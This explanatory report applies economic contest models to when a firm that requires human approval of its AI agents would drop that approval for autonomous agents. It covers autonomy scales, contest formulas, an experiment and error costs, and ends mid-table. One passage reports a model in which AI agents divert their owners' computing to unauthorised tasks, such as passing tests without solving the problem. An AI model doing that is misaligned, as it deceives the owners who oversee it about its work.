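# Contest models of when a restrained competitor switches to autonomous AI agents

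## The choice facing a competitor that keeps humans in charge of its AI

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions such as editing files, running code, sending messages or placing orders. Anyone who uses agents must decide which actions need a person's approval first. Approval takes time, and a rival that skips it may produce more. Contest models, which economists use to study competition for a prize, offer a way to calculate how much more the rival would have to produce before a careful competitor does best by dropping its approval requirement too.

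Two hypothetical software firms, Alder and Birch, sell competing accounting programs and want the same large customer. Both use the same coding agents. At Alder, an engineer must approve every consequential action, such as merging new code into the product or altering a customer database. If an agent finishes a change at two in the morning, it waits until an engineer arrives at nine. Birch's agents merge the code themselves, and its engineers read the logs afterwards. Birch gets more done in a week, but nobody is there to stop an agent that is about to delete the wrong table. Alder's managers have to decide whether to keep requiring approval.

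Firms already face this choice as a software setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in August 2026, on several plans, the company changed the default for new sessions of its coding agent to a mode in which an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. It also reports that business customers' developers who use the mode produce about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted to a project), but it describes no correction for the possibility that the busiest developers adopt the mode first.

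### What counts as autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) measure an agent's autonomy by how far its developers meant it to work without the user's involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role and illustrate each with the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked, for instance by summarising a page. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take any of them back. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions while the agent leads.

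The two highest levels of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* matter most here. At the lower of the two, the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. In the paper's example, the agent asks the approver for the key to an analysis tool and for approval of the report's format, and decides the rest itself. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who receives the finished report and can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

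The model, the tools and the computer stay the same throughout the example. Feng and colleagues use this to argue that an agent's autonomy is the developer's decision, separate from what the agent can do. A difference in technology therefore need not explain the difference between Alder's and Birch's output, and Alder could quickly adopt Birch's way of working by changing a rule.

A restrained actor is a firm, laboratory or state that requires a person to approve its AI's consequential actions beforehand. Its staff may be operators, collaborators, consultants or approvers. Switching, which game theorists would call defection, means letting agents act without that approval. On the five-level scale, the line falls between approver and observer. However, the scale's "user" can itself be an AI, so an agent whose actions a second agent approves could sit at the approver level with no human involved.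 Here, the owner of such an agent counts as having switched.

The other adjustment concerns people who watch the agent and can step in. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users stopped approving each step and let the agent run, the top users for more than forty minutes at a time. They also interrupted more often when something looked wrong. These users have more control than an observer, so a two-way split between human control and autonomy simplifies what happens in practice. But the agent does not wait for their approval, so a firm that works this way has also switched to autonomous agents.

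Graded scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work. Some recent scales apply the same role names to the machine, which can be confusing. For example, one scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes "AI as a consultant", a system that contributes only when a person calls on it. When "consultant" is one of the five user roles, it describes a person working with an agent that takes the initiative.

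### Premium, best response and threshold

Alder is choosing between supervised and autonomous AI. Suppose a team completes 100 units of work a month without AI, 150 with supervised agents and 180 with autonomous ones (invented figures). The autonomy premium is the extra output from autonomous agents relative to supervised ones, which here is 180/150 − 1, or 20%. In general, if autonomous output is g times supervised output, the premium is g − 1. The 80% gain over a team without AI is irrelevant to Alder's choice, because Alder already uses agents and would keep using them either way.

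The premium may not be positive. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that small errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, and the result may be poor even after the agent has used a lot of computing. But the essay also acknowledges that the material can be so complex that a person who intervenes introduces mistakes the agent would have avoided.

Whether a given autonomy premium justifies switching depends on what the rivals are doing. A best response is the choice that gives an actor the best outcome, given its rivals' choices. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather be together than at their favourite. If your friend goes to the one you like less, your best response is to go there too. A best response can still leave everybody worse off, as often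 happens in contests for a prize. The switching threshold is the smallest autonomy premium at which switching is the restrained actor's best response.

Three things determine when Alder switches, and the first is how output affects the chance of winning. Alder's managers want to win the customer, and a firm that writes 20% more code does not thereby win 20% more customers. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare the formula that links effort to winning with an ordinary production function. The contest formula gives probabilities rather than quantities, and each contestant's effort lowers the other's chance, so Alder's chance falls when Birch does more, even if Alder's own work has not changed. The noisiest contests are close to a lottery, so extra output adds almost nothing to the chance of winning, and only an enormous output premium would justify any risk. At the other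 extreme, the contestant who is slightly ahead wins everything, and a small premium can be enough.

Repairing errors uses up part of the premium. The firm bears some of the remaining damage and its customers, its rivals or the public bear the rest, but only the firm's own share enters its calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around this problem. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and falls much more slowly. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, deploying unverified agents becomes "privately rational", because the firm keeps the gain and others carry much of the risk.

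That argument is theoretical and does not quantify the premium, but it does suggest where the premium may be large. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. A human approver adds little time to such tasks, so removing the approver should gain little. Removing the approver could gain more on long, high-stakes tasks, which take substantial time to check, but those are also the tasks where an unchecked error does the most harm.

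The remaining input is how an actor values risk. Suppose autonomous agents offer a somewhat higher average profit and a small chance of a ruinous accident. An established firm may refuse them and a start-up with six months of cash may accept, even if they agree on every figure. Position in the race may also matter, which is the finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

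### Switching first and following

Alder may have to decide whether to switch first, while Birch still requires approvals, or whether to follow after Birch has switched. A small example shows that the answers can differ. The inputs are invented, and the results are this report's own calculations. One winner takes a prize worth 100. Each firm has a 50% chance of winning if both or neither have switched, and a firm that has switched has a 60% chance against one that has not. The table gives Alder's expected winnings under two assumptions about errors.

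| What errors cost | Birch's position | Alder keeps approvals | Alder switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points, paid by each firm that switches | Keeps approvals | 50 | 52 |
| 8 points, paid by each firm that switches | Has switched | 40 | 42 |
| An 18% chance, for each firm that switches, of a failure that destroys the prize for both | Keeps approvals | 50 | 49.2 |
| An 18% chance, for each firm that switches, of a failure that destroys the prize for both | Has switched | 32.8 | 33.6 |

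When each firm bears the losses from its own errors, switching adds 10 points to Alder's winnings whatever Birch does, from 50 to 60 or from 40 to 50, and loses it 8 points, so Alder should switch either way. Birch faces the same choice, so both firms switch and end with 42, when both could have had 50. The threshold in this case is the premium that raises a lone switcher's chance of winning to exactly 58%, where the gain from switching equals the 8-point loss. The extra output needed to reach 58% depends on the contest formula.

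When a failure destroys the prize for both firms, there is a narrow range in which Alder should follow a rival that switches but should not switch first. With these inputs, the chance of failure has to be between 16.7% and 20%. Switching improves a firm's chance of the prize by ten points in either case, but a firm that moves first exposes a 60% chance to the failures of its own agents, while a follower exposes only a 50% chance. Below that range Alder should switch in both situations, and above it in neither.

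Roussel and colleagues separate the same two questions for states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant fields. They derive two thresholds for each state, one for when its rival pauses and one for when its rival races. In the region between the thresholds, which they call Trust, each state would pause if its rival paused and race if its rival raced, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. The lower half of the table has this structure. However, their thresholds measure how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state preferred to pause, and do not include the productivity a state gains by letting its AI act alone.

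### From rent seeking to AI races

Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the theory behind these calculations to papers on rent seeking by Gordon Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and by Anne Krueger in 1974. Rent seeking is the use of resources to obtain a privilege such as a monopoly. In Tullock's game, as described in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, any number of players bid simultaneously for a prize of known value, and the bids determine each player's probability of winning. The players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings. Tullock's 1980 paper established the standard formula, in which the ratio of bids determines the odds, although Jia and colleagues find the same formula in a 1958 advertising model.

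In economists' models of patent races, firms spend on research and the first to succeed gets the patent. Loury published an early one in 1979. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) connected these models to models of rent-seeking. Models of AI races have drawn on patent-race models since 2016, when Armstrong and colleagues showed how the value of arriving first can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one of the newest, models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

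A search of this literature found no published estimate of the switching threshold. Some of the models fix the premium in advance. In each round of the experiment on falling behind, two players choose between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The researchers study how people behave given this 50% premium. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same step sizes in a game for language models and varies the risk that the winner suffers a setback.

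Other models solve for different quantities. Gan calculates the speed of development. In his illustrative scenario, three rival laboratories take 18 months to complete a stretch of development that would take 69 months under a common rule. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) derives the number of competitors above which firms automate. Automating saves a firm money but destroys some demand, and all firms in the market share that loss. A firm automates only if there are enough rivals to make its share of the loss smaller than its saving. If the loss is five times the saving, automation starts once there are six firms (own calculation).

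The switching threshold therefore has to be derived from an assumed contest formula, cost of errors and attitude to risk. It is the premium at which a competitor would be equally well off keeping approvals or dropping them, and it is specific to that competitor and contest. Even if Alder and Birch had the same agents and were pursuing the same customer, their thresholds would differ if an insurer covered only one of them against its agents' mistakes.

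## How contests turn output into winnings

A contest success function is a formula that turns competitors' outputs into their chances of winning a prize, or into their shares of it. Economists usually call what goes into the formula "effort" and measure it in money or hours. But as Jia and colleagues point out, effort can itself be the output of a production process with many inputs. The work AI agents complete can therefore go into the same formulas.

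Suppose Alder switches and its agents complete 120 units of work a month, while Birch's supervised agents complete 100. Depending on the formula, this 20% edge gives Alder anywhere from a 52% to a 100% chance of winning the customer. All figures for Alder and Birch below are this report's calculations from the published formulas.

### The ratio form

If A is Alder's output and B is Birch's, the ratio form gives Alder a chance of

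Aʳ / (Aʳ + Bʳ).

In Tullock's formula, Alder's odds, meaning its chance of winning divided by Birch's, are (A/B)ʳ, where A and B are their outputs and r is the contest's decisiveness. If switching multiplies Alder's output by g, it multiplies Alder's odds by gʳ, which is the odds multiplier x.

With r = 1, a 20% edge raises Alder's odds from 1 to 1.2 and its chance of winning from 50% to 54.5%. With r = 0.5 the chance is 52.3%, and with r = 5 it is 71.3%. In the earlier example, a firm that had switched had a 60% chance against one that had not, or odds of 1.5. A 20% edge produces those odds only if r is about 2.2.

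A given edge in output multiplies Alder's odds by the same factor whatever its starting chance. If the customer strongly prefers Birch, Alder might have only a 10% chance at equal output. Economists represent such favouritism by giving each firm's output its own weight. With r = 1, a 20% edge still multiplies Alder's odds by 1.2, but raises its chance only from 10% to 11.8%.

*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the ratio form from a few general conditions, or axioms, which *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* (Yu, 2025) restates. Under one axiom, more output always raises a firm's chance of winning, unless the firm is already certain to win. Under another, Luce's choice axiom, the odds between two firms don't depend on the other competitors. If a third firm, Cedar, joins with 100 units, the chances at r = 1 become 37.5% for Alder and 31.25% each for Birch and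 Cedar, but Alder's odds against Birch are still 1.2. Together, these two axioms imply that each firm has a score based on its own output, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the total of all scores.

The remaining axioms determine the form of the score. Homogeneity requires the chances to stay the same when every firm's output grows by the same factor, so each firm's score must be a constant multiplied by a power of its output. Anonymity requires equal chances for equal outputs, so the constants must be equal and cancel out of the chances.

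Luce's axiom is the easiest of these to doubt. If Cedar sells a near copy of Birch's program, it will probably take most of its customers from Birch, but the axiom implies that it takes them from Alder and Birch in proportion to what each had. Jia and colleagues report research suggesting that the axiom fails in many real contests. The proofs also need at least three contestants, and Yu points to counterexamples with two. For Alder and Birch alone, homogeneity requires only that the result depend on A/B, and many other formulas do.

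A derivation by Corchón and Dahm, which Jia and colleagues summarise, does cover two firms. The customer knows its own taste, but the firms do not. Let θ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how far the customer leans towards Birch, and suppose the firms consider every value equally likely. If the customer values Alder's offer at (1 − θ)A and Birch's at θB, it chooses Alder whenever θ is below A/(A + B). Alder's chance of being chosen is therefore A/(A + B), which is the ratio form with r = 1. The choice is random only in the sense that the firms do not know what the customer wants.

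A firm may also have strengths that don't depend on its current output, such as a well-known name. Yu weakens the homogeneity axiom and obtains scores of the form b + ayʳ, where y is output, a is a weight and b is a headstart. Suppose a and r are both 1, both firms have a headstart of 100, and Alder's output is 120 to its rival's 100. Alder's 20% edge then multiplies its odds by 220/200, or 1.1, instead of 1.2. If both firms' output rises tenfold, the multiplier increases to 1,300/1,100, or about 1.18, because the headstarts make up a smaller share of the scores.

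Luck may sometimes decide a contest regardless of output. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) considers contests in which a fair coin toss sometimes decides the winner. If the coin decides half the time, a 20% edge in output at r = 1 gives Alder a 52.3% chance of winning, and even unlimited output could not raise that chance above 75%.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that economists had overlooked an equally important family of formulas, in which the result depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. In this difference form, also called the logit form, Alder's chance is

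1 / (1 + exp[k(B − A)]),

where exp(z) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Alder's odds are exp[k(A − B)], and a larger k makes the contest more decisive.

In the difference form with k = 1, if Alder produces 1.2 units and Birch produces 1, the gap of 0.2 multiplies Alder's odds by 1.22 and gives it a 55% chance. If better AI models made everybody's agents ten times as productive, Alder would produce 12 and Birch 10, and the gap of 2 would multiply the odds by 7.4 and give Alder an 88% chance. Alder is 20% ahead both times, but the difference form depends on the absolute gap, so the same percentage lead counts for more as output grows. The ratio form depends only on relative output, and with r = 1 it would give Alder a 54.5% chance in both cases.

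The value of k depends on the unit of output, whereas r has no unit. If we measure output in thousands of lines of code instead of single lines, we have to multiply k by 1,000 to get the same chances of winning.

The difference form replaces homogeneity with the axiom that the chances must stay the same when every competitor's output grows by the same amount. If Alder and Birch each complete 100 more units, their outputs rise from 120 and 100 to 220 and 200. Alder's odds in the ratio form with r = 1 fall from 1.2 to 1.1, while its odds in the difference form do not change. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterises the family of intermediate formulas that satisfies a mixture of both conditions.

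Replacing output with its logarithm in the difference form gives the ratio form, with k as the exponent. Choosing between the two forms therefore means deciding whether a competitor's strength grows in proportion to its output or to the logarithm of its output.

Hirshleifer based much of his case for the difference form on war. In the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. But a country that surrenders may keep something, because even an unopposed victor finds it costly to locate and extract all the spoils. He also argued that an army gains most from extra troops when they take it from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The difference form fits this argument because it is steepest where the two sides are equal. The ratio form is steepest when a side has only 58% of its opponent's forces if r = 2, or 79% if r = 3 (own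 calculations from Hirshleifer's formula).

The forms also differ on whether peace, in which neither side commits any effort, can last. Under peace, each side has a 50% chance of winning. In the ratio form, one side could then raise its chance to 100% with the smallest possible commitment, so peace is never an equilibrium (a situation in which every competitor's choice is a best response to the others' choices). In the difference form, a small commitment raises the chance only slightly. In Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04 and a prize of 100, the first unit of effort would add about as much to a side's expected winnings as it costs, so both sides can stay at zero. This difference matters less for Alder and Birch, because a firm that keeps approvals still produces far more than zero output.

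### Contests that the best performance wins

In a rank-order tournament, the competitor with the best performance wins, and performance depends on output and luck. Alder may do more work on its program than Birch and still give a worse demonstration on the day the customer decides.

Suppose each firm's performance is its output multiplied by a random number, with all values between 0 and 2 equally likely. If Alder's output is 20% higher than Birch's, Birch wins only when Birch's random number is more than 1.2 times Alder's. That happens 41.7% of the time, so Alder's chance of winning is 58.3%. If the random numbers lie between 0.5 and 1.5, luck matters less and Alder's chance is about 66%. If luck changes performance by less than about 9% either way, Alder always wins. Without luck, the tournament becomes an all-pay auction, in which any lead in output guarantees a win. The ratio form approaches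 this result as r grows without limit.

Luck can also add to output or subtract from it. Jia and colleagues explain that if this luck is normally distributed, the chance of winning depends on the absolute gap between outputs, as in the difference form. The table compares the formulas.

| Contest | Setting | Alder's chance with outputs of 1.2 against 1 | Alder's chance with outputs of 12 against 10 |
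|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | r = 0.5 | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Ratio form | r = 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Ratio form | r = 5 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Difference form | k = 1 | 55.0% | 88.1% |
| Best performance wins | Luck multiplies output by 0 to 2 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Best performance wins | Luck multiplies output by 0.5 to 1.5 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Best performance wins | Normal luck is added; standard deviation of the difference in luck is 1 | 57.9% | 97.7% |
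| Best performance wins | No luck | 100% | 100% |

A tournament can produce either of the other two forms, depending on how luck affects output. Jia and colleagues describe proofs that it produces the ratio form with r = 1 if luck multiplies output and follows an exponential distribution. A related distribution produces other values of r. The difference form results if luck is instead added to output and follows a certain distribution. A low r can therefore describe a contest in which the best performance always wins but luck has a large effect on performance.

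These calculations assume that each firm keeps spending what it spent before. But a firm with more productive agents might save money instead, and its rival might respond. In *Success in contests*, Levine and Mattozzi (2022) let two contestants choose their effort freely, under any contest success function that treats them alike. They prove that if one contestant's costs are a fixed fraction of the other's at every level of effort, and the two actually compete, the contestant with lower costs keeps more of the prize's value after paying for its effort. A constant productivity edge lowers costs in this way if cost is proportional to a power of output, such as its square. In that case, the edge is an advantage under every formula in the table, although the size of the advantage varies a great deal.

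A less regular cost advantage may not help. In a counterexample by Levine and Mattozzi, one contestant has lower costs at every positive level of effort but gets nothing, while its rival wins for certain and keeps a seventh of the prize. So a cost advantage confined to some kinds of work could be worth less to Alder than the same average advantage spread over all kinds.

### Decisive contests and shared prizes

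Contests differ in how decisive they are, meaning how strongly relative output determines the result, and in whether one competitor takes the whole prize or all of them share it. The contrast people often draw between winner-take-all and proportional contests mixes these two distinctions. A raffle is winner-take-all, but a person who buys 20% more tickets than the only other buyer wins just 54.5% of the time. When two firms share a market with r = 5, a firm with 20% more output than the other gets 71.3% of the sales.

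The same formula covers prizes that can be divided and prizes that cannot, because its result can be a share or a probability. Suppose the prize is worth 100, r is 1 and Alder's output is 20% higher than Birch's. If they share the prize in proportion to output, Alder receives 54.5. If they hold a lottery with chances proportional to output, Alder has a 54.5% chance of receiving 100 and otherwise receives nothing, which is also worth 54.5 on average. Dubey and Sahi (2014), in *Eliciting Performance*, call the two versions isomorphic, meaning that their mathematical structure is the same. Only a competitor that cares about risk, or about winning as such, has a reason to treat them differently.

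Many small winner-take-all lotteries together work roughly like one shared prize, divided in proportion to each competitor's chance of winning. If Alder and Birch compete for 1,000 equally valuable customers, and Alder independently has a 54.5% chance of winning each one, its share of the customers will usually be within two percentage points of 54.5%.

A prize for the best performance may give a competitor that is far behind no reason to produce more. Suppose Alder produces a quarter of what Birch does, and luck multiplies each firm's output by between 0.5 and 1.5. Alder's best possible performance is then below Birch's worst, even if Alder increases its output by 20%. If the prize is shared in proportion to output, the same increase raises Alder's share from 20% to 23.1%. Dubey and Sahi show that when skills differ widely and luck is limited, a proportional prize produces more total output,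 because under a best-performer prize the weaker contestants give up and the strongest can then relax. When skills are similar, the best-performer prize may produce more, because anyone who slackens loses much of their chance of winning.

### An experiment with three kinds of contest

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, tested both distinctions in a laboratory with 144 Purdue University undergraduates, in twelve sessions of twelve people. Every participant played three contests for twenty periods each, against an opponent the computer chose at random each period. In one contest, the best performance won the prize. In another, a lottery picked one winner, with chances proportional to performance. In the third, the players split the prize in proportion to performance. The researchers used all six possible orders of the contests equally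 often.

At the start of each period, both players received 100 francs of experimental money and chose an effort between 0 and 100. The prize was also 100 francs. An effort of e cost e²/100 francs, so an effort of 50 cost 25 francs and an effort of 100 cost all 100 francs. The computer multiplied each player's effort by a random number to determine their performance. In half the sessions this number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 (low noise), and in the other half between 0 and 2 (high noise). Participants earned $24.50 on average and were paid for six of the sixty periods and for some later tasks, at 40 francs to the dollar.

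The table gives the observed averages and the equilibrium predictions for risk-neutral players who care only about money. Payoffs are in francs and exclude the initial 100.

| Contest | Noise | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Predicted payoff | Observed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performance wins | Low | 70.7 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Best performance wins | High | 50.0 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
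| Lottery | Low | 34.6 | 51.3 | 38.0 | 19.7 |
| Lottery | High | 31.1 | 46.1 | 40.3 | 25.8 |
| Shared prize | Low | 34.6 | 45.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Shared prize | High | 31.1 | 42.4 | 40.3 | 28.9 |

At the predicted efforts, a little more effort would cost a player as much as it adds to expected winnings. If both players in the low-noise, best-performance contest choose 70.7, another 1% of effort costs one of them about one franc and raises that player's chance of winning 100 francs by about one percentage point, which is worth one franc, so neither gains by changing. In the ratio form, producing 1% more than an equal rival adds r/4 of a percentage point to a player's chance of winning, or to the player's share if the prize is shared. Near equality, the best-performance contest was therefore about as decisive as the ratio form with r = 4 under low noise and r = 2 under high noise (own calculations).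 The lottery and the shared prize used r = 1, and noise made them slightly less decisive than r = 1 implies.

As predicted, effort was highest when the best performance won. More noise reduced effort in all three contests, though the evidence for the shared prize was only marginal. The theory predicts equal effort in the lottery and the shared prize, but the lottery drew more, 51.3 against 45.2 under low noise and 46.1 against 42.4 under high noise. The statistical tests treated each session as one observation, and there were six sessions at each noise level. Both differences had a p-value of 0.03, about the lowest this test can produce with six sessions.

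Participants also tried much harder in the lottery and the shared-prize contest than the equilibrium predicts. One reason may be that people like to win. In a later task, nearly 60% of participants paid for effort in a contest whose prize was worth nothing, and those who paid the most had also tried harder in the other contests. More risk-averse participants tended to try less. Cason and colleagues also suggest that people may prefer effort levels near the middle of the scale. That could explain both the excess effort where the prediction was near 30 and the shortfall where it was 70.7. It does not explain why the lottery drew more effort than the shared prize, since the predictions for those two contests were identical.

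The experiment supports the part of the argument about switching that says people accept higher costs to get ahead when relative performance is more decisive. It is weaker evidence about how people choose a technology. The participants could choose any effort from 0 to 100, knew what it would cost and chose again a minute later. A firm considering whether to drop approvals faces a yes-or-no decision that may be hard to reverse, and it does not know what errors will cost. The two players also had the same abilities and the same cost table, so neither could adopt a method that multiplied the output of each hour of work. However, the gap between the lottery and the shared prize suggests that a calculation based only on average winnings may underestimate how hard people compete when one winner takes everything.

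### Markets, patents and military power

It is hard to tell from data which formula applies. Researchers seldom observe effort directly, and Jia and colleagues report that the ratio, difference and normal-luck formulas are practically indistinguishable in real data. The choice of formula may still matter for AI. If r is 1.1 in the ratio formula and k is 1 in the difference formula, both give a firm that produces 1.2 units against a rival's 1 a 55% chance of winning, so past results at that scale could not distinguish them. If both firms' output then rises tenfold, the ratio formula still gives 55%, but the difference formula gives 88%.

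The ratio form with a shared prize is a reasonable starting point for a software market with many customers. According to Jia and colleagues, it is equivalent under certain conditions to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets the price. If buyers spend a total of 100 whatever the price, a firm that supplies 120 of the 220 units on sale receives 54.5. But a software firm, unlike a commodity producer, can copy a finished program for another customer at almost no cost. If most buyers choose the better program, a small lead in development work could win a large share of the market, which implies an r well above 1. Customers' reluctance to change supplier has the opposite effect, because it gives the established firm a head start. The contest for Alder and Birch's one large customer is winner-take-all, and its decisiveness depends on how much the firms know about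 what the customer wants.

Research contests provide the clearest argument for a particular value of r. In Baye and Hoppe's innovation tournament, firms run experiments and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If Alder runs 120 equally promising experiments and Birch runs 100, Alder has a 120 in 220 chance, or 54.5%, of having the best idea, so r = 1. The prize also grows, because the best idea tends to be better when there are more experiments. When the patent goes to the first firm to succeed, Baye and Hoppe's equivalence holds for r up to 1 and for firms that hardly mind waiting. Both models treat research as a series of random draws. If AI agents repeat each other's ideas, 20% more experiments will amount to fewer than 20% more draws. If everyone knows how to reach a goal and only the work remains, the contest is closer to one in which the largest effort wins. Economists have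 also modelled patent races this way, as all-pay auctions.

Military contests are the hardest to assign to one form. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form would fit better where the weaker side has places of refuge, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. The standard Lanchester equations of combat are more extreme than either form, since the side with the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, always wins. Hirshleifer also cites Dupuy's study of Second World War battles between Allied and German forces, in which the curves were steepest near equal strength, as the difference form predicts.

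That evidence is about forces already fighting, whereas AI agents would contribute to military power less directly, for example by speeding up weapons design or planning. If absolute gaps in strength do decide the outcome, a 20% edge would raise the chance of winning more between two large powers than between two small ones. With k = 0.04, one of Hirshleifer's illustrative values, a state with 12 units of strength against 10 wins with a probability of 52%, while a state with 120 against 100 wins with a probability of 69%.

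## How errors reduce the edge from autonomy

The contest formulas above count every unit of output in full. But some of what autonomous agents produce is wrong, and fixing it takes work that could have gone into winning.

### Gross and net premium

Suppose Alder's autonomous agents finish two tasks in the time its supervised agents take to finish one. One in ten of the autonomous tasks is wrong, and nobody notices until the work is in use. A wrong task is worthless, and repairing the damage takes as much work as three tasks, so each wrong task costs four tasks' worth in all. Net output is

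2 × (1 − 0.1 × 4) = 1.2.

The gross premium is 100%. Subtracting the output lost to errors and their repair leaves a net premium of 20%. All figures for Alder and Birch in this section are this report's own calculations.

Each additional percentage point of errors reduces the premium by eight points, so the premium disappears at an error rate of 12.5%. In general, if autonomous output is g times supervised output, a share q of it is wrong, and each wrong task subtracts d tasks' worth of output, net output is g(1 − qd) times supervised output. The premium disappears when q reaches (1 − 1/g)/d. With a gross premium of 20% instead of 100%, Alder could tolerate an error rate of only 4.2%.

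In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) examines the same trade-off by calculating how much time an error must waste before a faster method stops saving time overall. This threshold is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. On those figures, two razors save time overall if he cuts himself on fewer than 37% of mornings (own calculation). Alder's autonomous agents halve the time per task but add one extra error per ten tasks, so they save time overall as long as each error wastes less time than five tasks would take without them.

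Supervised work also has errors, and reviewers cost money. Suppose 2% of supervised tasks are wrong despite approval, and reviewing each task takes time worth a tenth of a task's output. Supervised net output is then 1 − 0.02 × 4 − 0.1 = 0.82, and the net premium rises from 20% to 46%. Autonomous agents could now make errors in up to 14.8% of tasks before the premium vanished. The two-to-one ratio already accounts for the time agents spend waiting for approval, so that time is not subtracted again.

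Review can take up much of the time in supervised work. In GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, an expert needs 404 minutes on average to do a task unaided and 109 minutes to review a draft. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every draft, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if every draft is perfect. GPT-5 alone produces a draft about 90 times as fast as the expert, but that figure doesn't account for the draft's quality.

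### Four ways an error can cost something

An error can lower a competitor's output, forfeit the prize, impose a separate loss or harm someone else. The table compares these four effects for Alder when Birch keeps its approvals. The prize is worth 100, decisiveness r is 1, and switching doubles Alder's gross output. Alder can expect 50 if it keeps approvals and 66.7 if it switches and makes no errors.

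| Effect of errors after switching | Alder's expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Net output falls from 2 to 1.2 | 54.5 |
| A 10% chance of forfeiting the prize | 60.0 |
| A bill averaging 10 | 56.7 |
| Harm averaging 10 to outsiders, for which Alder pays nothing | 66.7 |

Lost output lowers Alder's chance of winning through the contest formula, so it matters little when the contest is close to a lottery. A risk of forfeiture does the most harm to a competitor that would probably have won. Separate costs, such as compensation, cleanup or the loss of other customers, are the same whether or not Alder wins, so they matter more when the prize is small. The private error cost L is the extra expected amount of these separate costs as a fraction of the prize, here 0.1.

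One mistake can have several of these effects. If an agent deletes a customer's table, Alder may lose engineers' time and the contract, and may have to pay compensation. All three belong in the calculation, but counting the same lost hour as both lower output and an expense would overstate the loss.

A best response compares only the actor's own results, so harm to outsiders does not affect it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a person who is harmed because a firm's AI profiled them wrongly, and who may never learn why. Liability law can make the firm pay for such harm. Following the economics of accident law, Darapaneni et al. argue that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated it for AI agents.

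An actor can give almost no weight to the harm its AI agents cause, even when it suffers some of that harm itself. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models agents that divert some of their owners' computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The more capacity agents divert across all firms, the more likely an event that destroys part of every firm's output. Owners allow for this risk when they invest, but each firm is too small to affect the probability and so treats it as fixed.

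Suppose there are 1,000 firms, and each one that expands its use of AI adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of an event that costs every firm 100. Expanding then costs the firm itself 0.01 on average and all the firms together 10 (own calculation), so a firm will expand for any private gain above 0.01. In a contest between two firms, each bears a much larger share of a shared loss, so it cannot ignore the loss as easily.

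Pinter also lets owners pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. If every firm buys more of it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still reduce the common risk.

### How much review is worth buying

Alder could also review some actions and let the rest through. Darapaneni and colleagues write the average cost per action as

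c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The propagation factor β measures how much worse errors become when later actions that build on them also go unreviewed.

If β is 0, the answer is to review everything when h exceeds c and nothing when it is lower. With propagation, raising a slightly saves c and adds harm of h(1 + 2βa). The cost is lowest where these are equal, at

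a = (c − h)/(2βh).

The lowest-cost policy is to review everything if the formula gives a negative number, and to review nothing if it gives a number above 1. The table uses β = 1.5, as in the book's examples, and sets the cost of reviewing everything at 1 (own calculations).

| Harm as a fraction of review cost (h/c) | Cheapest unreviewed share | Cost at that share | Cost with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
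| 0.2 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
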